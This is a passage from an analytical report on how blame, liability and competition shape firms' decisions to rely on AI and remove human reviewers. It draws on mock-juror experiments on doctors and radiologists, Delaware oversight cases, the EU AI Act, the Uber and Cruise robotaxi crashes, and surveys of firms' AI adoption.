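Tobia and colleagues gave participants a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended a dose of chemotherapy, which was the standard 900 mg in some versions and 4,500 mg in others. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tobia and colleagues had 1,356 ratings after excluding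 people who had misunderstood the case.

Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with adults in the United States and Germany, and with German doctors. The doctors are relevant because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, as the AI recommended | Unusual dose, as the AI recommended | Standard dose, against the AI | Unusual dose, against the AI |
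|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. Following the AI therefore protected the doctor nearly twice as much as following custom. A doctor who rejected unusual advice from the AI and gave the standard dose was rated slightly worse than one who accepted it.

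Both effects were much smaller among US adults in 2023, at 0.42 points for the AI and 0.29 for the standard dose. People may have become less impressed by AI, but Tacconelli and colleagues also worded the question differently. All three of their groups rated accepting unusual advice about the same as rejecting it. On average, German adults gave slightly more weight to custom than to the AI, while German doctors gave more weight to the AI.

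Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern. People seemed more inclined to think a treatment was normal when the AI had recommended it. Tobia and colleagues expect the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as more doctors use AI. If they are right, doctors who accept AI advice may get some of the protection of custom before accepting it becomes customary.

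Unlike real jurors, the participants didn't hear expert witnesses from both sides or discuss the case with one another, and they rated reasonableness instead of reaching a verdict. All of the experiments also used the same invented patient.

### Radiologists and the AI that saw the problem

Later experiments asked mock jurors for something closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, led by Michael Bernstein. In the hypothetical case, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sues. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

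The AI takes the place of the peer in Scharfstein and Stein's model, where being wrong alone does the most harm to a manager's reputation. The experiment shows the penalty for being wrong alone much more clearly than the benefit of being wrong together. With about 260 people in each of the five groups, chance could easily explain the difference between 56% and 50%, but not the one between 56% and 75%.

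The benefit became clearer when participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Only a third then sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as perfect until they hear about its errors. A manager who expects to need a shared failure as an excuse might therefore want a record of the AI's error rate. But that record would also show that the manager knew the risk, which could matter more if the manager had removed the human check.

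How the radiologist had worked also affected the verdict. In a 2026 experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a similar case in which the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had wrongly disagreed. Among jurors told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care. Among those told that the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53% did. The radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake but had visibly taken more care, and this gave protection similar to what strict loan terms gave corporate bankers.

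The radiologist in these experiments resembles the wholesaler's clerk more than the finance manager. The radiologist and the clerk both check individual cases alongside an AI system, while the manager decides whether anyone should check them. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability is also likely to affect hospitals that introduce AI tools and developers who create them. The hospital's decision is the closest to the finance manager's, but in the experiments the hospital has already introduced the AI, and jurors never judged an executive who had removed the radiologist.

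They do suggest how a clerk will behave if the manager keeps one. A clerk who approves a fraudulent payment can expect some sympathy if the AI also rated it safe, but very little if the AI had flagged it, however good the clerk's reasons seemed at the time. The clerk therefore has a reason to agree with the AI even when their own reading of the invoice suggests the AI is wrong.

Almog's workers had the opposite incentive because their evaluator saw a whole record of answers and no disaster had occurred, whereas jurors look back at one bad outcome. A clerk might want to seem independent during an ordinary year, but also want to have agreed with the AI about any payment that later goes badly wrong.

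### Directors who lose the company's money

When an AI agent pays a fraudster, the company bears most of the loss, so its shareholders are the most likely to sue. US law makes it very hard for them to win against directors who made a bad business decision.

In a 2009 case, *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, shareholders sued current and former directors of Citigroup, a US bank that had lost billions on securities linked to risky home loans. They claimed the board had ignored warnings about the housing market. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about US companies, dismissed the claims that directors had failed to monitor this risk. Chancellor William Chandler reasoned that directors' duty of oversight does not make them liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging business risk. The shareholders would have had to show that the directors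 acted in bad faith.

The directors' protection didn't depend on other banks having made the same bets. A board that lost as much money alone, after an honest decision, could have used the same defence. The ruling therefore shows that the law is lenient towards business failure in general, not that it is more lenient when many companies fail in the same way.

Directors in such a case may still benefit if other companies failed too. Many of the warnings the shareholders cited were public signs of trouble in the mortgage market. It is hard to argue that directors must have acted in bad faith when most of their competitors saw the same signs and made the same decision. Escaping liability didn't mean keeping one's job. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, had resigned in November 2007 as the losses grew, and Chandler let the shareholders continue with a claim about his multimillion-dollar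 exit package.

Delaware's courts have been stricter when directors did not try to monitor a serious danger at all. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives below board level also owe a duty of oversight.

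Under these rulings, a finance manager who ran a trial, showed the board the results and then laid off the clerk would be fairly safe in court if the decision went wrong. A manager who gave an agent access to the company's bank account and never arranged for reports about its mistakes would be less safe, particularly if the agent broke the law. Copying competitors would be a poor substitute for investigating the decision. A manager who fears a lawsuit therefore has more reason to document the decision than to imitate competitors.

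### Duties to keep a person in charge

Some laws require human oversight regardless of industry custom. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

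These duties do not yet apply. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

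Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the finance manager could drop the clerk even after 2027. A colleague who uses AI to reject job applicants could not remove human oversight as freely. The postponement gives that colleague's competitors more time to form their own habits. A firm that expects others to keep a reviewer in name only may see little reason to train a real one before it has to.

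An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, generally bars companies from making decisions with serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan, by automated means alone. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but they can then usually ask for a human to review the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A lender therefore can't assume that it avoids the rule by having an employee pass on the result.

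The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to approve what an AI system does. But companies listed on US stock exchanges must maintain controls over financial reporting, and their chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the reports. A listed wholesaler could replace its clerk with another control, but its chief financial officer would still have to certify the reports. This gives at least one manager a personal reason for caution that doesn't weaken when competitors automate.

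If the law requires every competitor to keep a human reviewer, a company loses less business by keeping one, and a manager who removes the reviewer can't use industry practice as a defence. But it is easier for the law to require a reviewer than to make that reviewer willing to disagree with the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the 2026 radiology experiment, said that radiologists face many incentives not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". If reviewers in companies face the same incentives, they may rarely stop an AI system even when they have full authority to do so.

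## Removing the safety driver: Uber, Cruise and their rivals

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The job is expensive because the company still has to pay someone to ride in a car designed to drive itself. Over the past decade, developers of robotaxis (self-driving taxis) have taken people out of their cars one at a time. They did this on public streets while competing with named rivals, so it is easier to see who moved first than it was with a wholesaler's clerks.

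### Uber's second operator

When Uber began testing in Pittsburgh in 2016, two employees rode in each car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat alongside with a laptop and noted what the car did. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later asked why Uber had removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber called it an operational decision that let the company put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with the same two people.

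Fortune (2018) reported that some employees objected at the time and that one safety driver emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit. CityLab (2018) interviewed two former drivers whom Uber had dismissed for safety infractions. They described shifts of eight to ten hours, often on the same loop of road, during which they could go an hour or two without needing to touch the wheel. They said the second person had kept them alert and watched the pavements for people about to step out. Uber's spokesperson replied that the second person had only taken notes and had never been responsible for safety.

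The NTSB agreed with the drivers on this point. It found that the second person had been a layer of protection, and that the remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The driver in the crash described below looked down for nearly a third of her trip. If a second person had looked away as often but at unrelated moments, both would have been looking away at once about a ninth of the time. A second person probably gave less protection than this in practice, because they were often busy with the laptop.

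Uber's managers also received a warning after the change. In March 2018, days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed the unit's head, other executives and lawyers about safety, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Fortune (2018) quotes him as saying that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February. The managers therefore had evidence against their policy, but this doesn't show they ignored it because of their peers.

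### Was Uber copying Waymo?

Unlike Uber, most of its peers, including Ford, tested with two people in the car. For *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*, Jalopnik asked the other developers about their practice after the crash, and only Waymo, Google's sister company, said it tested with one person. Waymo had switched to one in 2015, after six years of development and a million miles on the road, but it still used two for new hardware, new software and unfamiliar cities.

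A manager who wanted to blend in would have kept the second operator. If Uber was copying anyone, it was copying the leader, Waymo, and the timing is suggestive. By CityLab's account, Uber's cars had passed their own first million miles by September 2017, the month in which Uber began to remove the second operator. But Uber didn't mention Waymo in its explanation to the NTSB, and its cars performed far worse than Waymo's. 12News, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between driver interventions, while Waymo's in California averaged about 5,600. *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (Claims Journal, 2018) gives a figure of about 1,250 for General Motors, the owner of Cruise. The roads differed and companies count interventions differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to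 1 between Waymo and Uber. Uber could therefore learn very little from Waymo's choice about whether its own cars were ready.

Uber's statement to CityLab afterwards is also evidence about motive. If its managers had relied on Waymo's example for cover, they would have had good reason to cite it then, but Uber defended the change on its merits. Perhaps it saw that mentioning Waymo would invite a comparison of the two companies' cars.

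Uber's managers did talk about rivals in other contexts. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the self-driving unit until the spring of 2017, had told Uber's chief executive that the work was a race in which second place meant losing. His text messages became public when Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets. They reflect the company's attitude but don't explain why it removed the second operator, since Levandowski had left by then. Miller, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, cited Waymo in his email to argue for caution. He wrote that he would have expected Waymo to ground its whole fleet over an incident like one Uber had just had.

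Competitive pressure fits these facts better than reputational herding. CityLab noted that Uber, unlike many of its main rivals, may have needed large numbers of self-driving cars as soon as possible to bring in revenue. More cars on the road also meant more data. Uber economised on equipment too. The Star's *Uber's use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions after Arizona crash* (2018) reports that Uber's newer cars had more blind spots than its older ones and its rivals' cars, a difference that a company trying to look like its peers would not have accepted.

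The managers' personal motives are harder to judge. Meyhofer had taken over from Levandowski only a few months before the change, and in Prendergast and Stole's model, managers who are new to a project make the largest changes. Uber also had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to visit the Arizona operation in April 2018. Meyhofer had good reason to want quick progress, but he would have had the same reason even if Uber had had no rivals to copy.

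### The Tempe crash and the person in the seat

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent a crash. Uber relied on the driver to deal with such cases.

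The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

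Uber's part in the crash looks larger than the word "contributing" suggests. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during testing because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

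Robert Sumwalt, NTSB's chairman, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The people who made the earlier decisions in that chain mostly kept their positions:

| Person or group | What happened afterwards |
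|---|---|
| Vasquez | Uber suspended her, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. |
| Other safety drivers | Uber laid off its Arizona drivers in May 2018 and its Pittsburgh drivers that July. The Pittsburgh drivers could apply for new positions. |
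| Meyhofer | He ran the unit until Uber agreed to sell it to another developer in December 2020. |
| Uber | Arizona suspended its testing after eight days. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. |

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern, in which responsibility for a failure can fall on a human who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

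Vasquez fits half of this description. Blame did fall on the lowest-ranking person present, and she was the only person prosecutors charged. But her control was not very limited, since she could have braked at any time, and both former drivers who criticised Uber to CityLab also held her largely responsible. One had lost his job for using a phone in the car. She did, however, have little control over how hard the job was. The NTSB's report reviews decades of research which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and that they get worse as it improves. Uber made monitoring harder when it removed the second person.

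Green, a commentator on human error, objects that the NTSB treated Vasquez as the sole probable cause although Uber had put her in that situation. But the NTSB does not assign legal blame, and the law bars its report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its finding about Uber's safety culture was as public as its finding about her. The unequal consequences for Vasquez and the company came from prosecutors and from Uber's decisions about staff.

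When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people back in every car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited the cars to a one-mile loop and 25 miles an hour. Uber now treated the second person as a safety measure, though its spokesperson had denied in March that the role was about safety.

### Cruise's collision and its briefings

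Cruise went further than Uber and removed the safety driver from its cars. It began a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody aboard, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

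A person in the driver's seat would probably have kept the car stopped after hitting someone. Cruise had remote staff who followed its cars. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the case for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, described in the report, one remote operator recalled seeing and hearing bumps and another saw the car already pulling over. The law firm could not confirm these accounts. If the notes are right, remote staff were watching the car but could not stop it in time, so their monitoring did not amount to human oversight.

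By the next morning, more than 100 employees had heard that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff then briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident and answer questions. The internet connection was poor, so the officials probably could not see the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the same video without interruption that afternoon and asked about the dragging. Cruise sent the federal regulator a copy within hours, but the Department of Motor Vehicles did not get one for ten days.

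Cruise told journalists less, showing them a video that ended just before its own car hit the woman. It kept showing them this video after its leaders knew the car had dragged her. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024) quotes a Cruise spokesman's message that "we have no obligation to share anything with the press".

The law firm found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that they were "under siege". The firm concluded that they had shown poor judgement but had not set out to deceive regulators. It was working for Cruise and its owner, and did not interview the regulators. It did find some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the department failed to notice the dragging. Still, a plan to hide the video would make little sense if Cruise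 was sending it to another agency the same day.

Cruise's messages show a fear of blame much more clearly than anything Uber told the NTSB. But the fear was for the company's reputation and arose after the collision. It explains how Cruise handled the briefings, but it is not evidence of why Cruise had removed its safety drivers two years earlier.

### Punishment for the crash and for the silence

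On 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit. General Motors reported its quarterly earnings the same day (Fortune, 2024). In its order, the department accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging, and in a public statement it also called the cars unsafe. Cruise stopped all driverless operation within days. Because the department raised both the alleged omission and safety, it is hard to attribute the suspension and shutdown to either one alone. The other consequences are easier to attribute.

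| Consequence | Who bore it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 950 driving systems | Company | Collision |
| Settlement with the injured woman, which press reports put at $8 million to $12 million | Company | Collision |
| Penalties of about $2.1 million in total from the federal regulator, the US Justice Department and a California commission | Company | Disclosure |
| Departure of 11 employees involved in the briefings | Individuals, including senior executives | Disclosure |
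| Loss of 24% of jobs | Staff in general | Halt in business |

Excluding lost business, Cruise paid more for the collision than for failing to disclose details of it. Individual managers faced greater consequences for the disclosure failure. The people whose departures the law firm's report links to the case had taken part, directly or indirectly, in briefing regulators. The report names no engineer or manager who lost a job for designing software that made the car pull over after hitting someone, or for deciding that the car needed no safety driver.

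Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, resigned on 19 November 2023. His case is less clear, because he was responsible for both the cars and the briefings and gave no single reason for resigning. The law firm did not finish its report until January, but it gave the boards of Cruise and General Motors spoken summaries as it worked. In the report, the firm criticised Vogt for his part in choosing the video for journalists and for disbanding the crisis team within a day. The December departures included the chief operating officer and the heads of law and government affairs.

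An engineer had played the video for regulators, and a paralegal had prepared the first written accident reports, but the law firm held that senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have made sure the facts came out. Elish's pattern therefore did not recur, possibly because the driver's seat was empty and Cruise had no employee in Vasquez's position. The nearest person to blame was the Nissan's driver, and Cruise's leaders did blame him, with some justification, since the police found him most at fault. For executives, removing the last human check may have a drawback that models of shared blame leave out, because it also removes the person most likely to take the blame for them.

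The two cases can't show whether executives lose more when they fail alone, because both companies failed alone. Meyhofer kept his job for more than two years after a death, although only one rival shared Uber's policy. Vogt lost his within seven weeks of a serious injury in a crash that another driver had started, although Waymo was running cars without drivers in the same city. If having a peer who made the same choice were the main protection, Vogt's job should have been at least as safe as Meyhofer's. The difference is easier to explain by what Cruise failed to tell regulators and by the loss of its permit, which stopped most of its business, while Uber could still earn money from ordinary rides.

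Robotaxi executives also have little reason to expect shared blame. Each developer builds its own driving software, so serious crashes happen to one company at a time, as the wholesalers' independent fraud losses did. A fault in a common supplier's software would be a better test of shared blame, but neither of these crashes involved such a fault.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business. This is the clearest case of a company giving its rivals as a reason for a decision about driverless cars, though GM gave them as a reason to leave the business.

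### What the rivals did next

The Tempe crash came just before California began accepting applications for tests with no driver in the car. About 50 companies were testing in the state, but Digital Trends reported that only two had applied, and suggested that the crash had made the others cautious. But they may not have been ready, since few companies had cars that could drive far without human help.

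Waymo was the first company to receive a permit, in October 2018, according to Verdict. It had begun running some cars without drivers near Phoenix in 2017. Cruise planned to launch a driverless service in 2019, which Robohub ranked as the second-boldest credible plan in the industry. Cruise postponed the launch that year, saying it needed more testing. The delay is equally consistent with caution after Tempe and with ordinary engineering trouble.

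Waymo did not retreat after Cruise's collision either. During 2024 it began taking paying passengers in Los Angeles and opened its San Francisco service to everyone. Waymo was usually the first to move, and it had its own evidence. It pulled its safety drivers only after tens of millions of miles of testing, according to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*. If it had removed them mainly because others were doing so, two well-reported failures should have made it reconsider.

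By 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in several US cities with no employee in the car. Early that year, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Tesla was well behind Waymo. It had started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it began running a few cars there without one.

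Tesla's use of monitors shows that an empty driver's seat may be a poor guide to oversight. From the pavement, a Tesla with an employee in the passenger seat looks much like a Waymo with a customer there, but only the Tesla has someone whose job is to stop the car if necessary. A rival or a board that counted cars with nobody at the wheel would have considered the two companies level several months too early.

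## Experiments that told firms how many rivals use AI

Ordinary firms misjudge how many of their rivals use AI too, and economists have used this in experiments. They ask firms to guess the figure, tell a randomly chosen group the real one, and compare that group's plans with those of the other firms.

### Italy: more robots, no clear change for AI

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run within the Bank of Italy's annual survey of companies with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions in early 2025. Each firm guessed what share of similar-sized companies in its sector used robots, AI or both. Half the firms then received the actual share, which the researchers had calculated from the previous year's survey. Every firm then predicted how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and stated its own plans.

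Among firms that received no figure, 93% had guessed too low by at least 2.5 percentage points. The average guess was 24.6 points too low.

| Answer about 2027 | Firms without the figure | Effect of the figure, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of competitors expected to use AI or robots | 19.3% | +8.1 |
| Firms planning to use robots | 37.6% | +6.7 |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 |
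| Firms planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 |

Only the first two effects are statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt these technologies, its own chance of planning to use robots rises by 0.704 points. (Cullen and colleagues had put this at 0.735 in an earlier version.)

They suggest that firms' plans to use AI changed less because so many firms already intended to use it, and because competitors were mostly still experimenting with it. A rival that uses robots has made a more serious commitment. Companies that used robots extensively typically put 15.5% of their investment into AI and robots, compared with 4% for companies that used AI extensively.

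But the results are too imprecise to show that firms don't copy each other's use of AI. The true effect could be as high as 7.4 points for predictive AI, which is more than the estimate for robots. The 4.6-point difference between the estimates for robots and predictive AI could also easily be chance, since it is only about one standard error if we treat the estimates as independent. The message also combined the two technologies, so a furniture maker told that half of its competitors used "robots or AI" might reasonably have thought of robots.

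A technical problem also let about 95% of the firms go back and change their first guess after seeing the right answer, and some apparently did, perhaps to avoid looking ignorant. The finding that the firms with the largest errors changed their robot plans most depends on those first guesses, so Cullen and colleagues had to replace them with estimates based on each firm's characteristics. The comparisons in the table don't use the guesses, so the problem doesn't affect them.

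### Twelve countries: more money for AI

Three of the same economists, working in a larger team, repeated the experiment with a message about AI alone. *Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission run together. The sample has 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries, and more than half of the firms have fewer than 15 workers. A senior executive, such as a general manager or finance director, answered for each firm in the last quarter of 2025, usually by telephone.

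The executives guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Half of them then heard both actual figures. These came from an earlier round of the survey, and each domestic figure was based on an average of 56 firms. The smallest group had only three firms, so some of the figures must have been rough.

On average, the guesses were 14 points too low for domestic firms and 7 points too low for foreign ones. Baumann and colleagues give a larger average gap, more than 20 points, in the summary of the central bank's edition, and Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, gives about 18. The article also reports that larger firms underestimated their competitors more than small ones did, possibly because they see themselves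 as leaders.

| Answer about the next twelve months | Firms without the figures | Firms with the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of domestic competitors expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Share of similar firms in Germany, France and Italy expected to invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of the firm's own investment planned for AI | 8.3% | 10.1% |

The figures therefore raised the share of investment that firms planned to spend on AI by 1.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. A company with an investment budget of 1 million euros would move another 18,000 euros to AI.

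Every executive who heard the domestic figure also heard the foreign one, so Baumann and colleagues separated the two effects by using differences in the executives' earlier mistakes. An executive whose guess was 20 points too low for domestic firms and correct for foreign ones learned only about domestic firms. They compared many such cases with similar firms that had heard neither figure, and estimated that each extra point of expected domestic investment raised a firm's own planned share by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign firms was −0.224, which is not significantly different from zero.

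These estimates fit the overall result. The message raised expectations by 4.3 points for domestic firms and 3.3 for foreign ones, and

4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224 = 1.7

which is close to the 1.8 points in the table. The split between domestic and foreign is less secure than the total, though. It assumes that firms with large errors about domestic rivals don't differ in some other way that makes them respond more strongly to the message.

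Baumann and colleagues found no significant effect of the message on whether firms planned to invest in AI at all. About 78% of the firms that did not receive the message already planned to spend something on it. This may reconcile the two experiments, because the main Italian results are about whether a firm would use AI, while the clear effect in the twelve countries was on how much it would spend.

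In both experiments, firms stated their plans soon after hearing about their competitors, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Such answers would not easily explain why figures from abroad made no difference, but even firms that answered sincerely may not carry out their plans. The researchers in the Italian experiment plan to ask some of the firms a year later what they actually adopted, according to its registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*. *Innovation Across Borders*, the registration for the twelve-country experiment, mentions a follow-up only as a possibility.

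### Germany: adoption a year later

The German experiment did follow firms over time. In *Firms' AI Adoption*, a plan registered beforehand, Menkhoff (2024) planned to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies in which generative AI made workers much more productive, and the third would learn how many firms in its own industry had adopted AI.

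Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that the information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity. Among firms whose respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, those that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This partly answers the objection that firms don't act on their stated plans.

A manager without the authority to adopt AI can't act on new information, whether they want to raise profits or protect their job. The importance of authority therefore doesn't show that managers are acting on personal interests.

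Menkhoff's other results are more informative about motive. The adoption he describes resulted from changed beliefs about productivity, which suggests learning. News about competitors also had direct effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they heard how many others used it, as we would expect if they now anticipated tougher competition. A price cut would do little to protect a manager from blame for an AI failure.

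### Three motives that predict the same answer

These experiments are good evidence that firms respond to their rivals' use of AI, but much weaker evidence about why. Cullen et al. and Baumann et al. consider only two of the four reasons for copying set out at the start, competition and learning. Managers' concern for their reputations would fit most of the results equally well.

The mathematics makes this clear. If we leave out foreign firms, the amount that a firm invests in AI in Baumann and colleagues' model is

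k = (1 − λ)ω + λK

where ω is the firm's estimate of how productive AI is, K is the investment it expects from competitors, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the value of AI to one firm depends on other firms' investment. News that rivals have invested more raises K, which is the competition channel. It may also raise ω, which is the learning channel.

Now suppose that rivals' investment makes no difference to the firm's profit, but that the manager loses reputation by doing something different from them. Let the profit be ωk − ½k² and the cost to the manager's reputation be ½r(k − K)², where r is the strength of that concern. The manager does best by choosing

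k = ω/(1 + r) + rK/(1 + r)

This is the same equation, with r/(1 + r) in place of λ. If r is 1, the manager gives equal weight to the evidence and to what rivals do, as a profit-seeking firm would if λ were 0.5. An experiment that changes only K and measures only k can't distinguish this manager from that firm.

The difference between domestic and foreign rivals also doesn't show whether firms are learning from their rivals or managers are protecting their careers. Domestic firms are closer competitors, and their experience is probably more relevant. But a finance manager at a Lisbon wholesaler is also more likely to look for the next job at another Portuguese wholesaler than at a foreign one, and the company's directors are more likely to know the Portuguese firms.

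Baumann and colleagues tried to detect the effect of competition by comparing different kinds of firm. Beliefs about domestic rivals had a larger effect in markets with many competitors (0.803) than in concentrated ones (0.418), as we would expect if firms were responding to competition. But the 0.803 estimate is statistically weak, and the effect could also be larger in markets with many similar firms because boards there have more managers to compare their own with. Cullen and colleagues, who studied robots in Italy, found somewhat larger effects in concentrated markets, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

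The comparison by size fits the reputational explanation less well. Reputational herding should be weaker among small firms because they are more likely to have an owner in charge, but the effect was 0.835 among firms with lower sales and 0.430 among those with higher sales. The estimate for the smaller firms is again weak, but fear of dismissal is unlikely to be the main reason for copying in a sample where most firms have fewer than 15 workers. The survey records each firm's type of owner, so the researchers could compare owner-managed firms with others more directly.

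### How to test for career concerns

A better experiment would vary what the board knows while keeping the manager's information about competitors the same. All the managers would learn how many competitors use AI. One randomly chosen group would also learn that the board will see this figure at the next annual review, after the manager has decided. Both groups would know the same things about competition and how useful AI may be, so if the group told about the board's review invested more, the likely reason would be that these managers expected to have to justify differing from their competitors. Almog's experiment with freelancers similarly varied whether an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

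To show reputational herding, the researchers would also need to know what each manager believed. They could ask whether AI would pay for itself at the firm, both before and after telling managers how many rivals use it. Managers who still expected it to lose money, but invested once they knew the board would see the comparison, would be copying rivals against their own judgment.

Researchers can't randomly assign how long a manager has been in the job, but they could compare how new and established managers respond to the same message about rivals' AI use. In Holmström's model, reputation matters most early in a career, but a stronger response from new managers would be hard to interpret because they may know less about AI and have more to learn from the message. Contract renewals, the nearest equivalent to a judge's election, would allow a better comparison. If managers whose contracts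 were about to end responded more strongly than equally experienced managers whose contracts had just been renewed, lack of knowledge probably wouldn't explain the difference.

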